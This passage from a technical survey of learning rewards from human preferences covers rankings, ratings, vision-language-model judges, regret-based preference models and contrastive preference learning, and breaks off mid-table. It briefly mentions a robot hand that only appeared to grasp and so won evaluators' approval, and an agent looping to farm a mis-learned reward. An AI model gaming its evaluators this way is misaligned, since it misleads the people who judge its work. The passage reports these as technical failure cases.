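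A small error in this sense doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that simply maximises the estimated reward falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learns from. The comparisons cover some actions too thinly, so the policy may pick one whose reward is overestimated. Pessimism addresses this by scoring each policy by the lowest reward still consistent with the answers. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, provided that the comparisons cover what the best policy does.

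Splitting each ranking into pairs gives a bound of the same form, with $n$ counting rankings. The bound for the full Plackett–Luce formula is larger by a factor of $K^2$, which is 16 for four clips. Zhu and colleagues think this factor comes from a loose proof, because the full formula gives a more precise estimate with enough data.

Neither bound shows how many pairs a ranking replaces. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) cites later work in which Lee, Yi and Oh prove that longer rankings reduce the number of questions if the program selects informative items. Lee, Yi and Oh also found that splitting rankings into pairs performed better in practice.

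### Grades and ratings

A graded preference records how strongly a person prefers one clip, for instance on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 is a tie. The 2017 loss can use the grade directly as the label $\mu$. The grade then sets a target for the size of the gap between the clips' summed rewards, as well as its direction. With a grade of 0.87, for example, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 0.87, which corresponds to a gap of 1.9. With a plain choice, the loss keeps falling as the predicted gap in favor of the chosen clip grows.

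Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) tried this on five simulated robot tasks in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* and report higher returns than with plain choices. They also trained a simple regression model on the first answers to predict later ones, which they say saved up to 30% of the human inputs. But a program generated the grades from known rewards, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether people can grade consistently. The grades also depend only on the better clip, so two excellent and almost equal clips get a grade near 1, which should mean a strong preference.

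With ratings, a person watches one clip instead of two and puts it in a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". This also lets them rate two clips as equally bad. An earlier method from White and colleagues (2024) sets a range of returns for each class and pulls each clip's predicted return towards the middle of its class's range. This erases real differences between two clips that are both "good".

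Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, propose a method called R4 that uses only the order of the classes. At each training step:

1. The program draws one rated clip from each of the $n$ classes.
2. The reward model predicts the return of each clip.
3. A sorting function turns these returns into ranks, from 0 for the lowest to $n-1$ for the highest. The ranks are "soft", meaning that they change smoothly with the returns, so that training can adjust the reward model through them.
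4. The loss is the mean squared difference between the ranks and the ratings.

If three clips have the ratings 1, 2 and 0 but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67$. The loss is zero when the two orders agree. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no mistakes, a reward minimises this loss exactly when it puts the classes in the right order. The older loss, by contrast, can exclude the person's true reward.

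With simulated ratings on six locomotion tasks, R4 learned significantly faster than PEBBLE, SURF and two other methods on three tasks and reached higher final returns on four. Every method received the same number of answers, so the comparison methods showed twice as many clips.

Eight people also gave 100 ratings per task in a study with recorded behaviour. They reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, and R4 outperformed the older rating method. But the participants didn't compare pairs, so the study can't show that ratings take less human effort than comparisons.

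The participants could choose their own scale, and they used between 4 and 12 classes. Some put only one clip in a class. To rate consistently, people must keep the same standard over many clips, but they tend to shift their standards as they see more. R4 allows for this by letting classes merge or new ones appear during training.

The table compares the maximum information each kind of answer can carry, ignoring ties. Real answers carry less, since, for example, most clips of an untrained robot would get the same bad rating.

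| Answer | Clips watched | Maximum information | Per clip | Extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two clips | 2 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | None |
| Preference on a five-point scale | 2 | 2.32 bits | 1.16 bits | Judging the strength of a preference |
| Ranking of four clips | 4 | 4.58 bits | 1.15 bits | Remembering and sorting four clips |
| Rating in one of four classes | 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits | Keeping a standard steady |

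People can also add a reason to a choice, which tells the learner which feature of the clip mattered.

### Demonstrations followed by comparisons

A demonstration gives more information than any of these answers because it shows a whole sequence of good actions. In their DemPref method, Palan and colleagues use demonstrations to roughly identify plausible rewards, then use comparisons only to choose among those. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues also combined demonstrations and comparisons in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018).

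Demonstrations and comparisons complement each other, since a demonstration gives the agent a starting point and comparisons can correct what the demonstrator did badly. But the person needs the skill and equipment to perform the task. Cao and colleagues object that DemPref needs many demonstrated actions before training begins.

### A vision-language model as the judge

A vision-language model is a network trained on large collections of images and text that can answer questions about pictures. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, put such a model in the place of the person in PEBBLE. Someone writes the goal in a sentence, such as "to open the drawer", and the program does the rest:

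1. It draws two images at random from those the agent has produced so far.
2. It asks the model what each image shows and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal.
3. It feeds the model's written analysis back and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no clear difference. It discards pairs labelled −1.
4. The reward model learns from the remaining labels with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

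Asking for the label straight away, without the analysis, gave lower success on three of four tasks.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to straightening a rope, with five runs each. It did as well as or better than a scripted teacher on every task except folding a cloth. It did better at sweeping a cube into a hole, perhaps because the scripted teacher's reward also gave credit for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

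The method also beat a version in which the model gave each image a score between 0 and 1. In the drawer-opening task, most of those scores were 0, so the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere. Absolute judgements may still work as ratings. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) collects ratings from the model and reports that they use its feedback more efficiently than pairs do. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) instead trains the policy directly on the model's preferences.

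RL-VLM-F did not reduce the number of comparisons. It allowed up to 20,000 pairs for each robot-arm task, while Christiano and colleagues used 700 human answers per robotics task in 2017. At four seconds each, 20,000 answers would take a person 22 hours. RL-VLM-F may need more comparisons partly because it compares single images. Christiano and colleagues estimated that single frames need significantly more comparisons than clips.

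### Do rankings help when a machine gives them?

A machine can rank several images in one call, so rankings might save money even if they tire people. Katkuri and colleagues tested this on three Meta-World tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model from OpenAI. After each new trajectory, the program asked the model four questions, each about two to five images. They compared using the Plackett–Luce loss on rankings with splitting each ranking into pairs. The table gives the average final success rate over five runs. The oracle baseline had access to the true reward.

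| Question | Loss | Model calls per run | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 3 images | Plackett–Luce | 728 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rank 3 images | Split into pairs | 728 | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rank 4 images | Plackett–Luce | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rank 4 images | Split into pairs | 728 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rank 5 images | Plackett–Luce | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
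| Rank 5 images | Split into pairs | 728 | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Compare 2 images | Bradley–Terry | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Compare 2 images, as in RL-VLM-F | Bradley–Terry | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| None (oracle) | – | 0 | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The largest gap between the two losses was 26% against 7%, on Button Press. Its p-value was 0.045 before correction for the number of tests and 0.405 after. No other gap came close to significance. With five runs and standard errors of up to 22 points, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but its results don't support the theoretical advantage of the full formula.

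More surprisingly, rankings of four images didn't clearly beat single pairs, even though each ranking gave six pairs from one call. The oracle reached 100% and 88% on the two harder tasks with the same number of steps, so the agent could learn them from a good reward. The weak point was probably the learned reward, and getting more pairs from the same images did little to fix it.

Katkuri and colleagues also tried asking for one ranking of three images at a time instead of four, which cut the calls to 182. Average success on Drawer Open was 49% with Plackett–Luce and 55% with splitting. Individual runs ranged from complete failure to 85% with Plackett–Luce and to 100% with splitting, which is too wide a spread to rely on the setting with fewer calls.

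### How often are machine labels right?

Wang and colleagues checked the labels against each task's true reward. On every task the model gave more correct labels than wrong ones, and it was generally more accurate when the two images differed more in progress. When the images were similar, it more often made mistakes or gave no preference. *PRIMT* (2025) compared labels with those of human experts and found the same pattern. It also tested language models that read a description of the behaviour, and they were more accurate when the two trajectories had greater contrast over time.

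People also find similar clips hard to compare, but models make some errors of a different kind. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from the RL-VLM-F prompt and found two recurring faults. The model tended to favour whichever candidate came second, and it sometimes attributed a feature of one image to the other. To address this, they have the model describe each candidate separately before comparing them, and they accept "no clear difference" more readily.

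If the program shuffles the order, a preference for the second position behaves somewhat like the random mistakes that the 2017 method allowed for. Asking again with the order reversed would expose it. A model that misreads a scene the same way every time is harder to deal with, because more labels only repeat the error. People can make this kind of mistake too, as when evaluators approved the robot hand that only appeared to grasp. *PRIMT* takes the experts' labels as correct, so its test can't show whether people or models are misled more often.

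To avoid wasting questions, Wu and colleagues also train a small network to predict whether the vision-language model will give a usable answer, and the program multiplies this probability by the information gain. A pair with a gain of 0.35 bits and a 20% chance of a usable answer scores 0.07, so it ranks below a pair with a gain of 0.15 bits and a 90% chance, which scores 0.135. The vision-language model also writes a rough reward function as code at the start, to get training past the stage of aimless movement. On six Meta-World tasks, SPEAR averaged about 88% success, compared with 65% for RL-VLM-F, and it also learned three tasks on a physical robot.

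Another approach accepts less accurate labels and limits the damage they can do. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use a small, cheap model because they consider large ones too expensive to query throughout training. From its labels they learn a potential $\Phi(s)$, an estimate of how close state $s$ is to the goal, and add

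$$F = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode, the discounted sum of these terms cancels down to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, as long as the potential is zero at the end. Every route from the same start therefore earns the same total bonus. Bad labels can slow learning down, but they can't make a different policy optimal. The price is that the task must already have a true reward for success, which learning from preferences was meant to do without.

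### What a person still has to do

Machine labels take little human time, but they still depend on human setup and on the model available. Wang and colleagues wrote one goal per task, and the wording can specify much of the reward. The goal for the sweeping task, "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", is nearly a reward function already. They also moved the camera so that the object was clearly visible, started the gripper close to it and made the robot transparent in the images. For the cloth task, they switched from Gemini-Pro to GPT-4V because Gemini-Pro performed poorly, and a usage quota then limited them to 500 pairs.

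Katkuri and colleagues likewise needed several trials with different camera settings to find tasks that worked. The models they tested particularly struggled with grasping, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a smaller model that anyone can download, produced no successful policy. The results in the table come from tasks selected because success was easy to see. A count of labels does not include any of this preparation.

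Someone also has to check the trained policy. In these simulations, a program measured success from the true state of the scene, but a new task usually has no such measure. Wang and colleagues warn that the reward may inherit the model's biases and advise examining the policy's behaviour before any safety-critical use. A model can also do part of the checking. *R2S-Eval* (2026) uses a vision-language model to compare videos of different robot policies and ranks the policies with the Bradley–Terry model, but the vision-language model first had to be tested against human judgement.

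A vision-language model can apply a written criterion, as the contractors did in 2017. It is less useful when the goal is hard to put into words, or when people want different things and the criterion doesn't say whose wishes count. RL-VLM-F also assumes that images show how well the agent is doing, and in its experiments the model judged each behaviour from a single still image. One image of an upside-down Hopper could show either a backflip or a fall.

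## Do people compare behaviours by reward or by regret?

A person who sees an upside-down Hopper would probably judge it by how they expect it to land. The reward models described so far ignore such expectations because they assume that people compare the partial returns of two clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same starting point. The system learns different things from the same answer depending on which assumption it uses.

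### Two ways to score a clip

For a clip $\sigma$ with $T$ steps, the partial return is $\sum_t r_t$. Regret also depends on the optimal value $V^*(s)$, the return that the best policy would earn from state $s$ onwards. If every action has a predictable result, the regret of the clip is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T)\right).$$

The first term is what the best policy would have earned from the start of the clip. The bracket adds what the agent earned during the clip to the most it could still earn from where the clip ends. Regret is 0 for a clip of perfect behaviour and positive for any other clip.

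The regret model puts this score through the same logistic function that the 2017 method applied to partial returns:

$$P_{\text{regret}}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \text{logistic}\left(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1)\right)$$

The second clip's regret comes first because less regret is better.

Suppose a robot in a corridor receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Two clips, each two steps long, start three steps from the goal. The robot walks towards the goal in one clip and away from it in the other.

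| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Best return from the start | −3 | −3 |
| Best return from the end of the clip | −1 | −5 |
| Regret | −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0 | −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4 |

The partial-return model gives each clip a 0.5 chance of being chosen. The regret model predicts that a person will choose the first clip with probability $1/(1 + e^{-4}) = 0.982$. If they do, the loss is 0.69 under the partial-return model and 0.02 under the regret model. The partial-return model can fit this choice only if its rewards change, for example by giving steps near the goal a higher reward. The regret model can fit it with the true reward of −1 per step.

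When luck plays a part, the formula above would blame a good decision for a bad result. Knox and colleagues therefore use a general version that scores each action by its expected result:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right] = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the best policy afterwards. The advantage of the action under the best policy is $A^* = Q^* - V^*$. It is 0 for the best action and negative for the rest. In the corridor, a step away from the goal has an advantage of −2, with −1 for the step itself and −1 for the step back.

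Knox and colleagues use a gamble in one of their proofs. A safe action earns 0, while a bet wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The bet gains 0.5 on average, so it has no regret even when it loses, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. If a win earns only 9, the bet loses 0.5 on average and the safe action is the better decision. A person who always chooses the clip with the higher reward would rank winning first, playing safe second and losing third in both cases, so nobody could tell from their answers whether the agent should bet. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret are always enough to find the best policies, whereas answers based on partial return sometimes are not.

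### What fifty people did

To see which model fits real answers, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The player loses 1 point for each step on plain road and 2 on brick, gains 1 for a coin, loses 1 for a roadblock, gains 50 for reaching the destination, and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. After driving the van on practice maps, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed participants who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

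Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate both scores for every clip. The average cross-entropy loss on answers held back for testing was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the regret model typically gave a probability of 57% to the answer the person chose, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin toss. Regret fitted better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

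More direct evidence came from pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return. Among these pairs, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started (with a rank correlation of at least 0.3), a tendency that partial return can't explain.

Knox and colleagues also trained policies on subsets of the answers. With about 180 answers or more, both models led to near-optimal policies. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often, although the difference was not statistically significant at 18. The researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help the partial-return model, and without those pairs it led to policies worse than moving at random.

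Learning from regret requires fewer answers but more computation. To calculate regret, the program needs the value of the best policy under each reward function it considers during training. Knox and colleagues approximated this using a set of policies prepared in advance. For each policy, they recorded how much of each feature, such as coins or brick road, it would collect from a given state, so they could quickly calculate its value under new rewards. This was manageable with six features on a small grid. Contrastive preference learning avoids the calculation by training the policy directly on answers assumed to reflect regret.

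The study covers one simple game whose rewards the participants had been taught, but it still raises a doubt about experiments with scripted teachers, including those on PEBBLE and SURF. Scripted teachers add up the true rewards in each clip, so their answers follow the partial-return model by design. These experiments therefore don't test how well a method learns from people who judge by regret.

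### An advantage function mistaken for a reward

If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that methods based on partial return work at all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Training with the usual loss fits a score per step whose sums predict people's answers. When the answers reflect regret, the score that fits them is the advantage $A^*$. The program then treats this score as a reward and trains a policy to maximise its sum.

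In the corridor, the agent would receive 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away, and it would still learn to walk to the goal. This works whenever the best action in every state scores 0, because then no policy can total more than 0, and always taking the best action totals 0. Such a reward can speed up learning, since each step's score immediately shows whether the action was right. In 100 small grid worlds, a standard algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward. But the agent doesn't need to learn by trial and error, because it could take the highest-scoring action in each state.

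The mistake causes harm when the best actions don't score 0. As with rewards, adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change the predictions for clips of equal length, so the constant can't be determined from people's answers. Suppose training adds 1.5, so that a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. Stepping away and back then gains 1, and an agent that maximises its total score will repeat this forever. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action at each step still walks to the goal.

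Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 training runs on small grids. The two ways of using the learned score performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which would do better from whether the agent could increase its total reward by going round in a loop. They reduced the problem by letting clips continue after an episode ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This moved the best scores closer to 0, but not all the way.

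The same explanation applies to chatbots. Developers usually train a language model to maximise the score of its next reply, as if the conversation ended there. The training code is the same under both preference models, but under the partial-return model it ignores everything the reply leads to. Under the regret model, the score already reflects the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct.

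### Can people learn to judge one way?

To compare behaviours by regret, people must know what the best policy would do. Someone who barely knows chess can count captured pieces but may not recognise a good sacrifice. Knox and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this limit. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) instead assumes that people estimate how the current policy would carry on.

Another response is to help people judge in the way the training method assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to do this with the delivery game: showing each clip's partial return or regret next to it, teaching people to calculate one of the two, and changing only the question. The table shows whether the answers fitted the intended model significantly better than a control group's.

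| Change | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score displayed next to each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Different question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

Displaying the score requires the true reward, so it only shows that people can be influenced. Training is more practical, but people trained to calculate regret did not carry the habit over to a new game about a spaceship. They reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on partial return. They also had less room to improve, because the control group's answers already fitted regret fairly well, and better than the partial-return group's answers fitted partial return after training.

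In the last test, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about outcomes had a significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the question about decisions again had no significant effect. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people take good and bad luck into account, but it significantly shifted their answers towards regret, which ignores luck.

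Making people's answers fit the model doesn't guarantee a better policy. In the original game, training people on partial return made their answers fit that model much better, but the policies learned from those answers were worse than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out. The groups had 9 or 10 people each, so the smaller effects need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

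### Regret for language models

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to text with a method called RePO. A state $s$ is the prompt and the text so far, and an action $a$ is the next piece of text. They define regret as

$$\text{regret}(s,a) = V^{\pi^*}(s) - Q^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the text. Knox and colleagues assume that the best policy takes over after the action, whereas Kim and colleagues assume that the original writer continues. A correct first step in a proof therefore has some regret if its writer usually makes a mistake later.

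The best policy here balances reward against staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model before preference training. Regret can then be written without any reward:

$$\text{regret}(s,a) = -\alpha \left(\log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} - D(\mu, \pi^*)\right)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the policy must stay close to the reference model. The logarithm is the score that direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses to train a language model on pairs of responses. RePO adds $D$, which measures how much the writer's later choices differ from those of the best policy. The model being trained takes the place of $\pi^*$.

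To estimate $D$, RePO also needs the probability that the writer gave to each piece of its text, which developers often don't have for old datasets. A simpler version, RePO_det, treats the writer as if it had been certain to produce the text it did.

Kim and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on about 69,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect solution to the same maths problem. RePO scored higher than DPO in 8 of 10 comparisons, covering five test sets and two model sizes. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the smaller model scored 80.5% with RePO and 77.3% with DPO. But KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, scored higher than RePO on all five tests with the larger model.

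RePO may also need fewer pairs. Kim and colleagues cut the endings off correct solutions and added up to 30,000 pairs in which the complete solution was preferred. This raised the smaller model's GSM8K score by 5.2 points with DPO and lowered it by 0.2 points with RePO, which still scored higher. The researchers conclude that RePO already favours complete solutions without training on such pairs. However, DPO started from 72.6% in this test, compared with 77.3% in the main comparison, so some of its gain may be variation between runs.

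These results support RePO as a training method, but they don't show that people judge text by regret. A program chose the preferred solutions by checking whether they were correct. Both solutions in a pair also started from the same problem and ran to the end. In that case, Knox and colleagues' two models make identical predictions, so the labels couldn't have favoured either.

### What labelling instructions should say

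Instructions should tell people whether to consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends, and whether a lucky result makes up for a bad decision. The 2017 instructions, which told people to judge only what they saw, encouraged them to judge by partial return. This suits a method that learns rewards from sums, if episodes have a fixed length. For a method based on regret, the instructions should ask which clip shows better decisions. People also need to practise the task first, and they should be able to answer "can't tell" when they don't know what good behaviour looks like.

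Changing the wording had only small effects, and one question moved answers towards the wrong model, so developers should check how people interpret the instructions before collecting many labels. They can do this by including a few pairs for which the two models predict different choices. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another has just escaped a crash with a scrape. A person who chooses the first car is counting only what happened in the clip.

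## How does contrastive preference learning train a policy without a reward model?

Most of the methods so far work in two stages, first fitting a reward model and then training a policy on it. Errors in the reward model carry over into the second stage, which is often unstable itself. If people judge by regret, their answers already indicate which actions are best, so contrastive preference learning (CPL) trains the policy directly on those answers. A related method from the same year removes the reward model but keeps the rest of the second stage.

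### Inverse Preference Learning: a value function but no reward network

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, start from the fact that a Q-function, which estimates the return that follows an action, already implies a reward:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state $s'$. An action's Q-value is the reward for that step plus the discounted value of the next state, so subtracting that discounted value leaves the reward. Suppose the agent is three steps from the goal in the corridor from the previous section, with $\gamma = 1$. A step towards the goal has a Q-value of −3 and leads to a state with value −2, so the implied reward is −1. A step away has a Q-value of −5 and leads to a state with value −4, so the implied reward is also −1.

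Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) adds up the implied rewards in each clip and puts the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula. Training adjusts the Q-function until the formula fits people's answers, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the value function and the policy. IPL therefore still assumes that people compare partial returns.

The method also needs a penalty on large implied rewards. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted answers, but it does change the Q-function, so without a penalty the implied rewards can keep rising. On one set of recordings of the Hopper robot, removing the penalty cut IPL's score from 73.6 to 10.4, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

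Hejna and Sadigh compared IPL with a reward model trained on the same scripted answers, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm for both. The table shows each method's average success rate over five Meta-World tasks.

| Scripted answers | With a reward model | IPL |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| 1,000 | 48.1% | 48.9% |
| 2,000 | 46.3% | 55.1% |
| 4,000 | 60.3% | 62.6% |

IPL was slightly worse than the reward model with 500 answers and better with more. Most of IPL's lead at 2,000 answers comes from two tasks on which the reward model's results varied widely between runs. With human answers on eight sets of recordings, IPL averaged 79.2 and the reward model 83.7, although IPL's results varied less between runs.

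Removing the reward network didn't clearly reduce the number of answers needed, but it did make the system simpler, with about 280,000 parameters instead of 350,000. It also avoids having to decide when to stop training the reward model, which usually requires holding back extra comparisons for checking. However, the implied reward changes as the policy does, which Hejna and Sadigh say sometimes makes learning less stable.

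### From advantage to policy

CPL removes the value function as well. It builds on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for acting less predictably:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

The term $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ is large when the policy gives an action a low probability, so a policy that spreads probability over more actions gets a larger bonus. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of this bonus. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm in PEBBLE, uses the same objective.

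The best policy under this objective doesn't always take the action with the highest Q-value. It chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its Q-value:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(Q^*(s,b)/\alpha)}$$

The value of the state, including the bonus, is $V^*(s) = \alpha \log \sum_b \exp(Q^*(s,b)/\alpha)$, so the denominator equals $\exp(V^*(s)/\alpha)$. Since the advantage is $A^* = Q^* - V^*$, the formula becomes $\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp(A^*(s,a)/\alpha)$. Taking logarithms gives

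$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

Suppose two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, and $\alpha$ is 1. The value of the state is $\log(e^2 + e^1) = 2.313$, so the advantages are −0.313 and −1.313. The best policy takes the actions with probabilities $e^{-0.313} = 0.731$ and $e^{-1.313} = 0.269$, which add up to 1. The better action has a negative advantage, whereas in the previous section its advantage was 0. The difference comes from the bonus for unpredictability and disappears as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

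Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, put this result into the regret model, which predicts people's choices from summed advantages. Replacing each advantage with $\alpha \log \pi$ gives a loss that contains only the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\log \frac{\exp \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\exp \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \exp \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

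The sums run over the steps of the preferred segment $\sigma^+$ and the rejected segment $\sigma^-$. Training needs only the recorded states and actions, the preference labels and the policy's current probabilities for those actions. The segments can start in different states. If they are one step long and start in the same state, a similar derivation leads to DPO.

When $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the exponential of each segment's summed log probabilities simplifies to the product of its action probabilities. Suppose the preferred segment has two actions, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 under the current policy, so their product is 0.2. The rejected segment's actions have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, so their product is 0.1. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first segment is $0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) = 0.667$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.667 = 0.405$. Training lowers the loss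 by making the actions in the preferred segment more probable relative to those in the rejected one.

The probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so training can't add a constant to every action's score. This removes the problem from the previous section, where such a constant could make an agent walk in circles. Hejna and colleagues prove that any policy CPL learns is the best policy for some reward function. With few answers, though, that function may not be the one the person has in mind.

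With unlimited answers that follow the regret model, CPL finds the best policy for the person's reward. The proof starts from the fact that the loss is lowest only when the policy predicts the right preference probability for every pair of segments. Because action probabilities sum to 1, adding over every possible last action shortens a segment by one step. Repeating this removes one segment of the pair, then all but one step of the other, which leaves the correct probability for each single action.

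### The link to contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a model to score positive examples higher than negative ones. In noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, the positive examples are real data and the negative ones are artificial noise. Hejna and colleagues show that their loss has the same form, with the preferred segment as the positive example, the rejected segment as the negative one, and each segment's discounted sum of log-probabilities as its score.

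InfoNCE, a 2018 loss for training image and sound representations, compares one positive example with many negatives. CPL takes this form when people rank several segments. Each segment in turn is the positive example, and all segments ranked below it are the negatives. If three ranked segments have products of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the loss for the first segment is $-\ln(0.2/0.35) = 0.560$ and the loss for the second is $-\ln(0.1/0.15) = 0.405$, for a total of 0.965.

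The form of the loss also makes some pairs change the policy more than others. The size of each adjustment is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the person's choice, which is 0.333 in the example with two segments. If the rejected segment had a product of only 0.001, the prediction would already be 0.995, and the pair would barely change the policy. CPL therefore learns most from rejected segments that the current policy might still produce.

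### Why a few answers can favour actions nobody has seen

The loss depends only on the ratio between the two products. If training halves both, one from 0.2 to 0.1 and the other from 0.1 to 0.05, the preference probability is still 0.667 and the loss is still 0.405. But the policy must then shift the lost probability to other actions, which may appear in neither segment.

Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions. People compare only the first two actions and choose each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these answers perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which usually takes the action that nobody has judged. Realistic tasks have far more combinations of state and action than comparisons, so many policies fit the answers equally well. On a robot, an unseen action can lead to a state that the recordings don't cover.

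The bias regulariser breaks these ties by multiplying the rejected segment's sum by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the product of 0.1 becomes $0.1^{0.5} = 0.316$ in the formula. The table shows the effect on the two policies from the example.

| Product for the preferred segment | Product for the rejected segment | Loss without regulariser | Loss with $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
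| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.948 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.405 | 1.174 |

The policy that gives the recorded actions higher probabilities now has the lower loss, but the loss no longer matches the regret model exactly. For the first policy, the formula gives the person's choice a probability of only 0.387, although the policy still favours the preferred segment.

Hejna and colleagues adapted the regulariser from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, a 2023 paper by An, Lee and others that also trains a policy on pairs of segments without a reward model. According to Hejna and colleagues, that method and CPL differ mainly in their loss functions.

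### Tests with simulated labels

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six Meta-World tasks. For each task, they partly trained a policy, recorded 2,500 attempts with random noise added to the actions, and cut 64-step segments from the recordings. They aimed for a success rate of about 50%, but the rates ranged from 16% on pressing a button to 60% on opening a drawer.

An oracle then labelled the pairs. The researchers trained a separate soft actor-critic agent with the true reward until it always succeeded, and used its value function to calculate each segment's regret. The labels therefore followed the regret model by design, as the scripted teachers for PEBBLE and SURF followed the partial-return model. Calculating regret was difficult even with the true reward. Several methods that should have given the same answer disagreed, so the researchers chose the one that agreed best with the others.

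The experiments used two kinds of dataset for each task. In the sparse data, every segment appears in just one comparison. The dense data has fewer segments but includes a comparison of every possible pair.

| | Sparse data | Dense data |
|---|---|---|
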